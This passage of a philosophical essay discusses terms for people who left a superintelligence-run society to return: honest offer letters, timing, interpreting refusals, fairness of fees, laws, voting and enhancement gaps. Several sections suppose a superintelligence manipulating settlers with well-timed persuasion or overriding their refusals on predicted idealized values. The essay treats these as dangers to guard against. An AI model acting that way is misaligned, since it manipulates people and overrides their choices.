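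An honest letter may still overwhelm settlers. If people in the transformed society live a century longer, no wording will make that sound neutral. But the longer lifespan is a reason to return, and hiding it would manipulate settlers more than mentioning it. Some settlers will not want to know such things, so the letter could arrive in a sealed envelope marked "This is about your right to return." Those who leave it closed would still know they have that right.

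### How often to repeat it

A single offer in year 5 would come too early for someone who changes her mind in year 30, while constant offers would become pressure. Suppose each offer wears down 2 percent of the people who would otherwise stay. Three offers over thirty years would persuade about 6 percent of them to leave, while yearly offers would persuade about 45 percent. The real rate is unknown, and it may fall as people get used to the offers. Even so, an AI-run society could empty a settlement by repeating offers that contain nothing false.

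A superintelligence that watched the settlement closely would know who had just lost a husband or quarrelled with the council, and an offer that week might succeed where one a year earlier would have failed. Letters should therefore go to every adult on the same fixed dates, perhaps once a decade, with an extra one if the terms change. Residents should be able to make requests on any day, so that the long gaps between letters restrict only the AI order. Ana could also cancel future letters, as long as she could restart them and the council kept the latest one where she could find it.

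### Getting an answer that is her own

*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* suggests putting the question to the person as she was before AGI and reversing, as far as possible, any manipulation that has already happened. These safeguards suit someone deciding whether to leave, but the first would block someone who wants to return. Ana wanted to leave in year 0, so her earlier self would always give that answer, whatever she wants at 60. Her son was born after AGI, so he has no pre-AGI self to ask. Reversing manipulation is also risky, because someone must decide which of Ana's beliefs are her own and then change the others, which takes the same power over her mind that caused the worry.

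Before leaving, Ana could write down what might make her want to return, such as a serious illness or a child who wished to go. If her reasons in year 30 match the list, there is less cause to suspect that someone planted them. If they don't match, someone she trusts should interview her, but her return should not be refused on that basis, since people can develop plenty of new reasons in thirty years.

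A critic of the proposal to separate deliberation from competition argues that if persuasion becomes powerful enough, nobody can tell whether the other side is thinking honestly or manipulating them. Small groups whose members trust each other can still deliberate, but they cannot pass on what they learn to anyone outside. Ana would have good reason to ignore even a truthful letter from a superintelligence, because a skilful lie would look the same. This is another reason to settle the terms in year 0 and leave a copy with the council. Ana can then check the most important part of the letter against a document that predates any attempt to win her back.

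Waiting also helps. In the experiment with debaters, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study found that 36 to 42 percent of one model's effect remained after a month. So if Ana says yes, the AI order could ask her again after six months, without contacting her in between, and act on the second answer. A superintelligence's effects might last longer, though. Six months is also a long time for someone who is ill, so she should be able to get treatment while she waits.

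Training might help her resist AI persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training had 42 percent lower odds of giving in to it afterwards, though the result was only just statistically significant. People in a settlement that avoids AI might dislike such lessons, and the lessons may not work against a system much more capable than the one in the experiment.

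### Reading a refusal

Experiments on Nozick's "experience machine" suggest caution in concluding that Ana and her neighbours are happy where they are, even if she and almost all of them say no. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while making them believe everything was real. Most people say they would not enter it, and many philosophers took this as evidence that people value reality as well as pleasure. When Weijers (2013) tested Nozick's version in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 84 percent of 79 students chose reality.

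In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) reversed the question. He asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all their lives and to say whether they wanted to leave. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 percent chose to leave when they were told nothing about their real lives, 13 percent when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 percent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people favour the life they have had so far, whether it is real or virtual, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

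The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* uses the 13 percent figure to show how strong the bias is, but people can prefer a pleasant illusion to prison without being biased. The Monaco result is better evidence, since half the students turned down a life most people would envy. But each group had only 24 students, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. In another version, life outside was nothing like the one people had known, which is close to Ana's situation. According to Weijers, 59 percent of De Brigard's students preferred to stay in the machine, as did 71 percent of a more varied group tested by the philosopher Basil Smith.

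Later experiments suggest that attachment to the status quo is real but only partly explains why people refuse Nozick's experience machine. Weijers asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in such a machine, and 55 percent favoured it. That was 40 points more than in Nozick's version, but only about 12 of those points came from neutralizing the status quo. The rest came from choosing for someone else and from removing distractions in the story.

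Relationships may matter more than inertia. In Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, 42 percent of 140 people thought they should accept a place in a machine. Among 101 others who were told that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, 68 percent thought so. A settler who refuses to leave her sister may have a good reason that has nothing to do with inertia. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as a possible cause, and a settler could reasonably fear a move she might not be able to undo.

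A low rate of return therefore wouldn't show that the settlers are content or that the AI order is keeping them out. Changes to the offer and better questions could separate some of the causes. Letting friends and relatives apply together would show how many people stay only for each other. The messenger could ask Ana what she would advise a stranger to do, since *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports that some people who reject the machine for themselves would recommend it to someone else. The messenger could also use the heuristic in *Reversal test*, which treats a proposed change as if it were the status quo, and ask whether she would move to the settlement if she already lived in the AI order. If she wouldn't, habit or attachment probably explains much of her refusal. That is worth pointing out to her, but she may still stay.

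Visits have the opposite bias, toward staying. After a year inside the AI order, Ana is used to life there, and going home would disrupt it. She should therefore return to the settlement at the end of a trial visit and make her decision there.

### Acting on what she would want

The AI order might think it could avoid these difficulties by working out Ana's idealized values. Suppose it predicts with great confidence that she would want to come back if she understood everything and had time to think. She refuses because she falsely believes that people inside live like prisoners. She will soon die of a disease that the AI order could cure. Respecting her refusal then looks like giving Fred the empty box because he asked for it.

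If Ana refuses only because of a false belief, though, the AI order can correct it and ask again. If she then agrees, her own request is enough and the argument is unnecessary. If she still refuses, the prediction must rest on something harder to explain to her, such as values she would develop only after years of reflection. Nobody outside the AI order could check that, which makes the argument dangerous, because the AI order could use it to dismiss every refusal.

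Ana might well be grateful afterwards, but that would be weak evidence that it was right to bring her in. Hill says that people who come out of isolation peacefully tend to appreciate the medical care and company they find, but those who died after contact cannot give their view. If people favour whatever life they are used to, Ana might come to endorse either outcome. She would also have lost the life she chose, on the judgement of a system she left to avoid.

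Emergencies are harder, and even Brazil's no-contact policy makes exceptions for them. If Ana is unconscious and left no instructions, doctors could treat her in the settlement, or take her inside for treatment and then bring her home. In either case, they could then ask her what she wants. This might save her life while still letting her choose where to live.

Predictions about idealized values could still improve the offer. If the AI order predicts that learning a particular fact would change many settlers' minds, it should include that fact in everyone's letter. It should also look for and include facts that would make people more determined to stay.

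### A specimen offer

A letter to Ana in year 30 might read as follows. The numbers are invented.

> Dear Ana,
>
> You may come and live in the AI order. You have had this right since you left, and it lasts as long as you live. I enclose the terms from year 0. Your council has its own copy, so you can check that nobody has changed them.
>
> Most people here are healthy at 60 and expect to live far longer than you would in the settlement. Machines do nearly all the work. Many of our customs would seem strange to you, and some would probably upset you. Some treatments change the mind or body in ways that we cannot reverse.
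>
> So far 212 people have come here from the settlement, and 31 of them have gone home. I enclose letters from six people who are glad they came and six who are sorry.
>
> You can apply alone, or together with your son or friends. You can also visit first. After a visit we would take you home, and you would decide there.
>
> You do not have to answer. If you do nothing, we will write again in year 40, unless you ask us not to. You can contact us at any time before then. If you ask to come, we will check with you once more after six months. If you are ill, you can have treatment while you wait.
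>
> People wrote this letter without help from AI. The last page is from your council, and we have not edited it.
>
> Tomas, who left the settlement in year 12

Ana may not believe the letter. She can compare its terms with the council's copy, ask Tomas about neighbours they both knew, and send a friend to look around and report back. If she still isn't sure, she can put it away.

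## Setting the price, timing and conditions of return

The letter to Ana encloses terms that the AI order wrote in year 0. These terms must set what she pays, how long she waits and which laws she must accept. Harsh terms could make her right to return nearly worthless, while generous ones could seem unfair to the people who stayed. The right terms depend largely on whether Ana, who left as an adult and knew what she was doing, should bear the results of her choice.

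### Whether Ana should bear her losses

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the classic argument that people should bear the results of their own gambles. Knight (2013), in *Luck Egalitarianism*, sets out Dworkin's distinction between two kinds of luck. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, when someone accepts a risk that she should have foreseen and could have declined. Brute luck is how all other risks turn out. An investor whose shares rise has good option luck, and a man hit by a meteorite has bad brute luck. Dworkin thought that if everyone started with a fair share of resources, justice requires compensation for the meteorite but not for a lost gamble, because the chance of losing was "the fair price of the possibility of gain".

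On this view, Ana bet that life under superintelligence would go badly, and she lost. If she had been right, she would have been safe in the settlement and would not have owed compensation to the people who stayed.

But leaving was an unusual gamble, because nobody in year 0 could work out the odds and Ana could not avoid gambling, since staying was a gamble too. Knight (2015), in *Abandoning the Abandonment Objection*, answers similar doubts that Nicholas Barry raised about everyday decisions. He argues that a gamble can be deliberate even if the gambler has some of the facts wrong, and that people who must choose an occupation are still responsible for the one they pick, because they could have picked another. His reply works less well for Ana, who had only two options and no experience of either.

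The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected in 1999 that theories like Dworkin's abandon the imprudent. She imagined a driver who makes an illegal turn and causes a crash, and whom the emergency services leave to die by the road when they learn he has no insurance. She also worried about people who earn little because they look after others. A woman who followed her sick father into the settlement would, on a crude reading of Dworkin, have chosen her own poverty. Officials would also have to pry into people's lives and pass judgement on them to separate bad choices from bad luck. An admissions office applying Dworkin's test would have to ask Ana why she left, what she had read beforehand and whether her husband had pressed her.

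Knight thinks that a theory of responsibility can avoid these harsh results. In one of his examples, Bert rides a motorcycle without a helmet because he likes the wind in his hair. A bad crash will probably change Bert's outlook so much that he is only partly responsible for what he chose before it. The state should then pay for his essential treatment, but it need not replace the motorcycle and could ask him to contribute. Ana has had thirty years to change, so her case is at least as strong as his. By the same reasoning, the AI order should support and treat her but need not pay her the dividends she missed.

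He also suggests giving people the average result they could have expected from their choice, whatever actually happened. This would be hard to apply to Ana, because in year 0 some people expected superintelligence to make everyone rich and others expected it to kill everyone.

Knight rejects the simpler answer of guaranteeing everyone a minimum however much others lose. Suppose that 100 units is enough to live on, and that half the population has 200 units while the other half has 99.9. Under a strict guarantee, it would be better for everyone to have exactly 100, even though half the population would lose 100 units each to give the others a tenth of a unit each. This is a good objection in a society where the minimum is expensive, but it hardly matters in an AI order that could support all the leavers with a tiny part of its wealth. The AI order can therefore guarantee Ana a decent life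 without settling whether Dworkin was right. The argument about responsibility concerns what she should get beyond that.

### The freedom to change one's mind

The economist Marc Fleurbaey thinks that people who regret an earlier choice should often get more than the minimum. His *Freedom with forgiveness* (2005) defends the fresh start, meaning help to escape some of the consequences. He compares a frugal person, who saves steadily, with a spendthrift who mismanages her share of resources and later wishes she had saved. Fleurbaey thinks it would be fair to tax the first to help the second, though most people feel otherwise. He considers being able to change one's mind an important freedom, and without help the spendthrift has to live out a plan she no longer believes in.

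To compare the two, Fleurbaey measures how much worse off regret makes someone using the equivalent initial share, which Calo-Blanco (2012) explains in *Responsibility, freedom, and forgiveness in health care*. This is the smallest amount of resources with which a person, choosing by her present values, could have reached a situation as good as her actual one. For the frugal person and for a spendthrift who regrets nothing, it equals what they started with, because they spent it as they still think best. For a regretful spendthrift it is lower, because she could have done just as well with less money by spending it differently. Fleurbaey recommends making the lowest equivalent share in the population as high as possible, by taxing people early and paying some of them later.

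Ana's equivalent share depends on how much of her thirty years outside she now considers wasted. She may wish she had stayed for the medicine but still be glad that she married her husband and raised her son in the settlement. Few people regret half a lifetime completely, and no official could measure how much of it Ana regrets.

Dworkin replied that a fresh start would let the spendthrift "have the proverbial cake and eat it too" (quoted in Calo-Blanco, 2016, *Health, responsibility and taxation with a fresh start*). She would enjoy spending her money and then get the benefits of having saved it. Fleurbaey answers that hardly anyone would object to a fresh start if it cost other people nothing. The objection must then be to the cost, but every kind of redistribution costs somebody something.

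His answer is unusually strong in Ana's case because the spendthrift used up her resources, while Ana left most of hers behind, where the people inside could use them for thirty years. Admittedly, she got to live the life she wanted.

Incentives are the harder problem. If people who regret their spending receive money, contented spendthrifts will pretend to regret theirs, and young people will save less because they expect to be helped later. Fleurbaey shows that a forgiving policy still differs significantly from an unforgiving one when people can lie about their preferences. He finds that the best policy also restricts early choices, for example through compulsory saving. People who had to save have less to regret, so the later payments can be smaller and liars have less to gain. These restrictions leave spendthrifts who never change their minds worse off, because they would have preferred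 to spend the money.

For people who leave an AI order, the equivalent of compulsory saving is an unsellable claim on resources. At 30, Ana would have preferred the tractor to the claim. A neighbour who also wanted a tractor and never regrets leaving gets nothing for going without one, so in effect he bears part of the burden of giving Ana a second chance.

Some of Fleurbaey's critics would let people buy insurance against changing their minds and leave the uninsured to bear the consequences. In *Fair income tax with endogenous productivities and a fresh start*, Calo-Blanco (2021) gives Fleurbaey's reply that such a market would collapse. Nobody can observe regret, so everyone with a policy would claim, and the premium would have to be as large as the payout. A guarantee of return is harder to abuse if it pays only people who move back, because a contented settler who might lie for cash is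 unlikely to leave his farm and friends for a life he does not want.

Fleurbaey's argument is meant for people whose values have changed. *Fresh starts* (2015) distinguishes that kind of regret from the kind that comes from learning something new. Ana might have come to want a longer life, or she might have discovered that people inside are freer than she had expected. She may not know which mattered more. The terms should be the same in both cases, because someone who was honestly mistaken deserves help at least as much as someone whose values changed, and because setting different terms would require the kind of interrogation that Anderson objected to.

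### Who should pay for a fresh start

In *Fresh Starts for Poor Health Choices*, the political theorist Andreas Albertsen (2015) argues that fresh starts look fair mainly because their defenders choose mild examples. Albertsen examines one by Vansteenkiste, Devooght and Schokkaert, in which everyone has 300 units of resources and spends half early in life and half later. Half the population lives healthily throughout. The others spend their first 150 units on unhealthy pleasures, and half of them then regret it. By their new values, those who regret it got nothing from the first 150 units, so they have had the equivalent of only 150.

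The defenders would tax everyone 30 units in the first period. In the second, they would offer everyone who had lived unhealthily a 120-unit voucher that pays only for healthy activities. People who regret nothing have no use for it, so they don't claim it. Everyone ends up with the equivalent of 270 units.

Albertsen then changes the example. The cost to everyone else rises as more people regret their choices, and if all the unhealthy people did, the tax would have to be 50 units instead of 30. Someone who spent 200 units early on instead of 150 would have a larger claim because she wasted more. In a version with three periods, a person who adopts a healthy life and then goes back to her old one gets help both times. By the end she has spent 420 units, while everyone else has had only 260.

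Albertsen objects that the policy frees some people from their past choices by limiting what others can do. The policy's defenders reject a tax that falls only on people who live unhealthily, because it would be unfair to those who regret nothing. Albertsen asks why a tax on everyone is not unfair for the same reason. As a compromise, he suggests treating past spending as worth half its cost to someone who now regrets it. In the original example, that would cut the tax from 30 units to about 17, but accepting the compromise would also mean conceding that people should bear part of the cost of their choices.

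These objections are serious for a generous health service with a fixed budget, but they have much less force against admitting Ana. Even if all 10,000 leavers came back and drew the $1.6 million yearly dividend in the AI Futures Project's scenario, it would cost each of the 8 billion people inside about $2 a year. The AI order should pay this out of general funds. Taxing the settlement instead would charge people who don't regret leaving and who would be far poorer than anyone inside.

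The result would be different if a billion of the original 8 billion people had left. Giving them all full shares would take an eighth of the total from those who stayed. Those who stayed would still have no less than if nobody had left, but they would lose the windfall from the others' absence, and they could reasonably ask to give it up over several years.

### What latecomers cost a shared scheme

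Insurance schemes have a practical reason to charge people who join late. Adverse selection is the tendency of people to join a scheme only when they expect to take out more than they put in. Suppose 100 people could share the cost of their medical care. Eighty are healthy and will need $1,000 of care each this year, and 20 are ill and will need $11,000 each. If everyone joins, each pays $3,000. But a healthy person who can sign up on the day she falls ill would do better to wait. If all 80 wait, the 20 who are ill must pay $11,000 each, which is what they would have paid without insurance.

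Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, uses a surcharge to discourage people from joining late. Part B, which covers doctors and outpatient care, is optional. People who delay joining pay an extra 10 percent of the standard premium for each full year they could have been enrolled but weren't, usually for as long as they have the insurance. People who were covered through a current job can join later without a penalty. The standard premium will be $209.40 a month in 2027, according to *2027 Medicare Parts A & B Premiums and Deductibles* (2026), a fact sheet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Someone who joins seven years late will therefore pay an extra $146.58 a month, for a total of about $356.

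At that rate, she saved about $17,600 in premiums by waiting and now pays about $1,760 a year in surcharges, which will cancel the saving in ten years. If she joined at 72, she would break even at 82 and lose money after that. The break-even period is ten years for any length of delay, ignoring interest and later premium increases. But the standard premium covers only about a quarter of what an average older member costs, and taxpayers cover most of the rest. Even with her surcharge, she pays little more than 40 percent of that cost. The penalty's main purpose is therefore to make people join while they are healthy, since it recovers only a small part of the cost of those who don't.

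On the same scale, Ana's premium after 30 years away would be four times the standard one, or about $838 a month. The threat of this would have done little good, because a late penalty works by changing what people do earlier, and hardly anyone gives up life under superintelligence to save on insurance premiums. Medicare's penalty also treats long absences in the opposite way from a fresh start. It grows the longer people wait, whereas in Albertsen's example the people who spent most on a life they regret have the strongest claim to help.

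Germany instead bars most people who have turned 55 from returning to statutory health insurance if they have been outside it for the previous five years. Most employees belong to statutory funds, whose contributions depend on income and not on age or health. Civil servants, the self-employed and people with high salaries can insure themselves privately, which is often cheaper for someone young, healthy and childless. The rule was introduced in 2000 because private premiums tend to become a burden later, when switching back would save money.

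The age limit is tolerable because private companies must offer the people it excludes a basic insurance policy with a capped premium. If an AI order barred Ana at 60, she would have only the settlement's doctors. An age limit also puts pressure on people who are close to it. At 54, Ana might move inside without really wanting to, only because she would soon lose the chance.

Private insurers in Germany have to save part of what their younger members pay to help cover the costs of old age, but this money generally does not transfer with a member who returns to a statutory fund. If it did, the fund would lose less by taking her in. A better solution might therefore be to transfer Ana's trust with her, so that even a poorer AI order than the one imagined here would have less reason to turn her away.

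UK pension law makes rejoining the default. Since 2012, employers have had to enrol most workers in a pension scheme. A worker who opts out within a month gets her contributions back. About every three years, her employer must enrol her again if she is still eligible, though she can opt out again. Roughly one in ten newly enrolled workers opt out. The share of eligible employees who save in a workplace pension rose from about 55 percent in 2012 to nearly 90 percent a decade later.

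Someone who rejoins a British workplace pension scheme pays no penalty, although her pension will be smaller because she and her employer missed some contributions. This works because most of these schemes give each worker her own account. A latecomer draws on her own savings, not her colleagues', so adverse selection is not much of a problem.

An AI order could not bring Ana inside every three years and leave it to her to object, but it could use the same method to restore legal rights. Someone who gave up her claim to resources in year 0 could get it back automatically every ten years, without having to move or do anything else, and could then give it up again. If half of the people without a claim kept the restored one each time, only one in eight would still be without a claim after the third restoration, in year 30.

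### Joining under laws that others wrote

The laws may trouble Ana more than the money. She will have to live under everything the AI order enacted in the past thirty years, though she had no vote on any of it. The UK would face the same difficulty if it rejoined the European Union (EU), which it left in January 2020.

Santos (2026), in *Can the UK Rejoin the EU?*, explains that the UK would have to apply under Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union, as new applicants do, rather than cancel its departure. Every member government would have to agree, the European Parliament would have to consent, and all the member states would then have to ratify a treaty. Applicants must accept existing EU law, so most of the bargaining is about how soon each part will apply to them. The UK would have to accept laws passed after it left, such as the AI Act of 2024.

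Britain would also lose its old privileges unless it could negotiate them again. As a member it kept the pound, stayed out of the passport-free Schengen area and chose which of many policing and justice measures to join. From the 1980s it also received a rebate on its payments to the EU budget. British governments won these terms as members, when they could veto decisions that needed unanimous agreement, a power applicants don't have. New members must promise to adopt the euro eventually, but the formal terms can be stricter than the practice. Sweden joined in 1995 and still uses the krona.

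Britain is still debating whether to apply to rejoin the EU. Keating (2026) reports in *Brussels reacts to Burnham's EU rejoin gambit* that in September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, dropped his predecessor's refusal to consider rejoining. But according to Keating, the EU would want overwhelming support across British parties before it began talks. Martill (2026) warns in *Burnham has said the unsayable on Brexit. What happens now?* that the governing Labour Party would also have to face the terms of accession and the electoral risks. By mid-November, Hughes (2026) was arguing in *Burnham Goes Cold on Rejoining the EU* that Burnham had backtracked.

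A summit on November 20 produced smaller agreements, including a plan for 100,000 young people to move in each direction for up to three years. In *Options for Britain*, Duff (2026) expects Burnham to include full membership among the options he puts before parliament, but expects no strategic decision until after the next election. Duff also thinks no halfway status would work for either side, so the UK would have to choose between rejoining and staying as it is.

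Ana will similarly have to accept the AI order's current laws, because it cannot run a separate legal system for each year in which people left. Any exemption she had before leaving will probably lapse unless the terms from year 0 preserve it. Only 52 percent of British voters chose to leave the EU in 2016, and a country that rejoined by a similar margin might soon leave again, so the EU wants broad support for rejoining. The six-month wait before Ana confirms her request is a similar safeguard.

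However, the UK has a large economy to offer and can turn down terms it dislikes. Ana has almost nothing that the AI order needs, and she may be ill. If her admission required everyone's agreement, one person out of 8 billion could keep her out. That is another reason to settle her terms before she leaves. She could also accept treatment for ageing and go on living in the settlement. Duff rules out a similar option for Britain, but an exception for one woman would not disrupt any constitutional order.

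The terms should distinguish laws that apply to everyone from laws aimed at returners. Ana should obey the general laws from the day she arrives, perhaps with warnings instead of fines during her first year for minor offences she could not have known about. Laws aimed at returners should bind her only if they were in the terms from year 0. For example, if people inside vote in year 20 to stop returners from owning homes, that vote should not affect her.

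She also needs a vote of her own. Most immigrants to the United States must live there as permanent residents for five years before they can apply for citizenship, which gives them time to learn how the country works. But people who grew up in a country can vote without knowing much about it, so ignorance does not justify a long wait. A large influx into one town could justify a short wait. All 10,000 settlers would be too few to change the result of almost any general election, but if they all moved to a town of 20,000, they would become a third of its population. Requiring a year's residence before voting would give the town and the newcomers time to get used to each other. A permanent disadvantage would be much worse, because it would create the classes of citizens that the judges in the Alaskan dividend case wanted to avoid.

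### What remains when admission is almost free

If admitting someone costs close to nothing, a charge to recover that cost makes little sense. Most of the case for preventing adverse selection also disappears. Medicare needs healthy people to pay premiums while they are well, but if machines produce nearly everything, the people inside aren't paying for the system, so Ana did not weaken it by staying away.

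Waiting could still be a problem in one respect. If everyone had stayed outside until superintelligence had proved safe, nobody would have been inside to watch over it in the early years. The people who stayed inside took a risk that later benefited Ana. But a penalty in year 30 cannot spread that risk more fairly, and if the prospect of easy return had made people slower to hand their institutions to a superintelligence, that might have been good.

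A charge might also test whether an applicant is serious. Requiring applicants to wait six months and then confirm the request is a better test, because their ability to pay a fee depends on their wealth, not just their sincerity. After thirty years of 30 percent annual growth, a fee that seems trivial to people inside could be more than everything Ana owns.

Things that machines can't multiply are different, because if Ana gets a house on a particular beach, someone else does not. She should pay for it on the same terms as anyone else, with no extra charge for having been away. If people wait in line for such houses, her place should date from the day she applied, since dating it from year 0 would put her ahead of someone who had been waiting for 29 years. She should not be able to demand her old home back from a family who moved in lawfully. That rule should not apply to the land that the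 AI order set aside for leavers in year 0, since nobody else has a claim to it.

Votes are scarce too, in the sense that each new voter slightly reduces the influence of all the others. But young people have the same effect when they reach voting age, and nobody charges them for the right to vote.

Status is the hardest of these goods to share, because it depends on ranking above other people. If Ana's new neighbours earned their reputations over decades, the AI order cannot give her an equal one, but it can avoid making her position worse. A lifelong surcharge would mark her as a latecomer every time she received her dividend, even after people had forgotten why the surcharge was imposed.

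### Two sets of terms

The strict terms below borrow from the American, German and European rules. The forgiving ones follow Fleurbaey, including his restriction on early choices.

| | Strict terms | Forgiving terms |
|---|---|---|
| On leaving | Ana may sell everything she owns, including her claim to resources | She may not sell her claim, and if she gives it up she gets it back every ten years |
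| When she can apply | Once every five years, until she is 65 | On any day, at any age |
| Income | The usual dividend, less 1 percent for each year away, for life | The full dividend from the day she arrives, with nothing for the years she missed |
| Medical care | Emergency care at once, and treatment for ageing after five years | Everything at once, even while she waits to confirm her request |
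| Land | Whatever she can afford to buy | An ordinary home, and the land reserved for her in year 0 |
| Law | All current law, including later laws against returners | All current law except later laws against returners, with warnings for minor offences in the first year |
| Voting | After ten years | After one year |
| If she leaves again | She may not come back | She may come back on the same terms, but can claim reserved land only once |

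The difference in income would matter least, although it looks large. After thirty years away, Ana would lose 30 percent of her dividend under the strict terms. If the full dividend were $1.6 million a year, she would still receive $1.12 million, about 45 times the scheme's starting dividend of $25,000 in that scenario. She would be poorer than her neighbours but would not lack anything that money could readily buy. The cut would save each person inside only about 60 cents a year, even if all 10,000 leavers returned after thirty years.

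The rules on timing could harm her far more. In rich countries today, roughly 3 or 4 percent of 60-year-old women die within five years, and Ana's risk might be higher after three decades of the settlement's medicine. She could therefore die during a five-year wait to become eligible for treatment. If she changed her mind a month after the deadline in year 30, she would have to wait until her last chance in year 35, when she would be 65. With the five-year wait for treatment, she would be 70 before she could have it.

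The ban on coming back a second time would also do harm by deterring some people from coming back even once. If Ana moved inside and was unhappy, she could go home only by giving up the AI order for good. Knowing this, she might never dare to try. Under the forgiving terms she could come and go, and the limit on land would stop her from collecting a new plot each time.

The strict terms would probably make people think harder before they leave the AI order, and defenders could cite this in their favor. But the terms would also keep some people in that order who sincerely want to live without it. They might help the settlement, since fewer members would leave it, but only by keeping some of them there against their wishes.

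Under the forgiving terms, Ana can't trade her claim for the tractor when she is 30. That is a real restriction on someone who is leaving to get away from other people's plans for her, but it is small compared with what she could lose at 60 under the strict terms.

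## Enabling a returner to take part

Under the forgiving terms, Ana could move in, draw a full dividend and vote after a year. She might still be unable to follow a public meeting or keep up with conversation at dinner if her neighbours remember everything they read and think several times as fast as she does. Her abilities are the same as they were in the settlement, where she managed well, but the society around her has changed.

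### How a society determines who is disabled

The philosopher Allen Buchanan would call Ana disabled. *Choosing Who Will Be Disabled* (Buchanan 1996) distinguishes a defect, which is a fact about someone's body or mind, from a disability, which is a mismatch between her abilities and what her society's main form of cooperation demands. Dyslexia makes life hard in a society that relies on written documents, but would go unnoticed in one without writing. A society has some choice about how its members cooperate, so when it changes those arrangements, it also chooses who will be disabled.

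The anthropologist Nora Ellen Groce found that in the 19th century, hearing people on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, grew up using sign language. About 1 in 155 islanders was born deaf, compared with about 1 in 5,700 Americans. Deaf islanders worked, married and took part in town affairs like everyone else.

Including more people usually involves a trade-off. Arneson's *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?* examines a fuller version of the argument from *From Chance to Choice* (2000), which Buchanan wrote with three colleagues. People at the margins want to take full part, but everyone also has what the book calls a "maximizing interest" in the most productive and rewarding form of cooperation they can manage. If a family plays bridge, a small child is left out, but if they play snap, the adults get bored. The book tentatively suggests bringing as many people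 as possible up to a good enough level of participation before giving much weight to productivity.

Arneson doubts that any such level has special importance. Strict priority for people below it could also justify vast spending for tiny gains. He would judge each adjustment by how much it improves people's lives, with extra weight for those who are worse off. He adds that a society makes many small decisions about inclusion rather than one large one. A person whose mental illness makes them disruptive at work may still vote as wisely as anyone else. An AI order could likewise give Ana a ballot she understands without redesigning its physics laboratories for her.

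Arneson's worry about cost is weaker in a society that rich, but its members' time is still scarce. If the AI order slowed down one public procedure for everyone, and each of 8 billion people lost a minute a year, the total would be about 15,000 years of human time annually, or a year and a half for each of the 10,000 leavers if they all came back. A slow version that only returners used would take up almost none of other people's time.

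### Whether her neighbours would outrank her

Someone who is disabled in this sense still has the same rights as her neighbours. Buchanan defended that equality in a 2009 article, "Moral Status and Human Enhancement". Moral status is how much a being counts for its own sake compared with others. Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer to them is a person, and being better at these things does not raise a person's moral status. A brilliant reasoner has no stronger right to life than a mediocre one. On his view, an enhanced human would be a person with the same moral status as Ana.

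The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012) replies in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that there may be further thresholds of moral status. They would work like the introductory, intermediate and advanced classes at a language school, where small differences in ability don't change a student's class but large ones do. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and people have more, so Agar thinks there is probably a higher level that radically enhanced "post-persons" would reach. He thinks we can't describe that level properly, because anyone who understood the reasoning it requires would already be capable of that reasoning.

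Ana might have to wait for medical treatment until doctors had treated every post-person. Doctors today would likewise give an expensive new treatment for Parkinson's disease to every human patient before they considered a rhesus monkey, even though experiments on monkeys helped to produce it. Post-persons might even be justified in experimenting on Ana. None of this would require cruelty, since Agar assumes that post-persons would treat ordinary people exactly as they deserve. He concludes that we should not risk creating post-persons, but that advice can't help someone who returns when they already exist.

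Agar's argument extrapolates from only three cases, rocks, sheep and people, and each step adds a new capacity. Sheep can feel, and people can also give and ask for reasons. Faster or deeper reasoning looks more like an improvement in what people already do. Agar would answer that we should defer to sincere beings who reason better than we can, as weak mathematics students defer to strong ones. But the students lose nothing by deferring, while Ana would be accepting that she mattered less on the word of people who stood to gain from it. Their sincerity would not be reason enough to defer, since slaveholders were often sincere too.

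Ana is more likely to lose control of her own affairs. Courts now appoint guardians for adults who can't manage their money or medical care, and what counts as managing depends on the tasks that adults normally face. As Arneson notes, the philosopher Daniel Wikler observed in 1979 that whether someone qualifies as able depends on how his traits fit the way people around him cooperate. If an ordinary contract in the AI order has more conditions than an unenhanced person can keep in mind, a well-meaning judge who considers Ana everyone's equal might still put her under guardianship.

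The terms from year 0 should therefore guarantee full legal rights to anyone with the abilities of an ordinary adult of that year. Courts should also have to judge a returner's competence when she has the help she normally uses. These rules would stop officials from acting on Agar's conclusion, though they wouldn't refute it.

### When enhancements go out of date

Enhancement could leave people behind even if they never went away. In *Yesterday's child*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2019) considers parents who edit the genes of their embryos to improve their children. If the technology gets better every year, children conceived in 2035 will have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030. Each cohort falls behind permanently, because effective genetic enhancement has to happen at the embryonic stage. Sparrow expects employers to prefer the newest workers and social rank to depend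 partly on when a person was enhanced. People with no enhancement would become obsolete too. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) calls the resulting competition between cohorts an "enhanced rat race".

*Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, a critical reply in Bioethics Today, points out that the argument relies on speculation about rapid progress. Sparrow accepts rapid progress only for the sake of argument and is sceptical of claims that it will be exponential. An AI order would make rapid progress more likely, but even a superintelligence might have to wait for edited children to grow up before it knew whether an edit had worked.

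Late joiners don't always come off worse than early ones, as the table shows for enhancements that arrive soon after year 0.

| Kind of enhancement | Ana at 60, compared with people her age who stayed | Her son at 22, compared with people his age born inside |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable, such as a drug or a removable device | She gets the same version but has had less practice | He gets the same version but has had less practice |
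| Permanent, and effective at any age | She may get a better version than the early adopters have | He may get a better version than the early adopters have |
| Effective only before birth or in early childhood | No difference, because they were also too old for it | He has missed it, while they have an old version |

Waiting is an advantage when an enhancement is permanent and works at any age. Ana would have room in her head for the far better memory implant that surgeons offer in year 30, but someone who accepted an earlier implant in year 2 might not.

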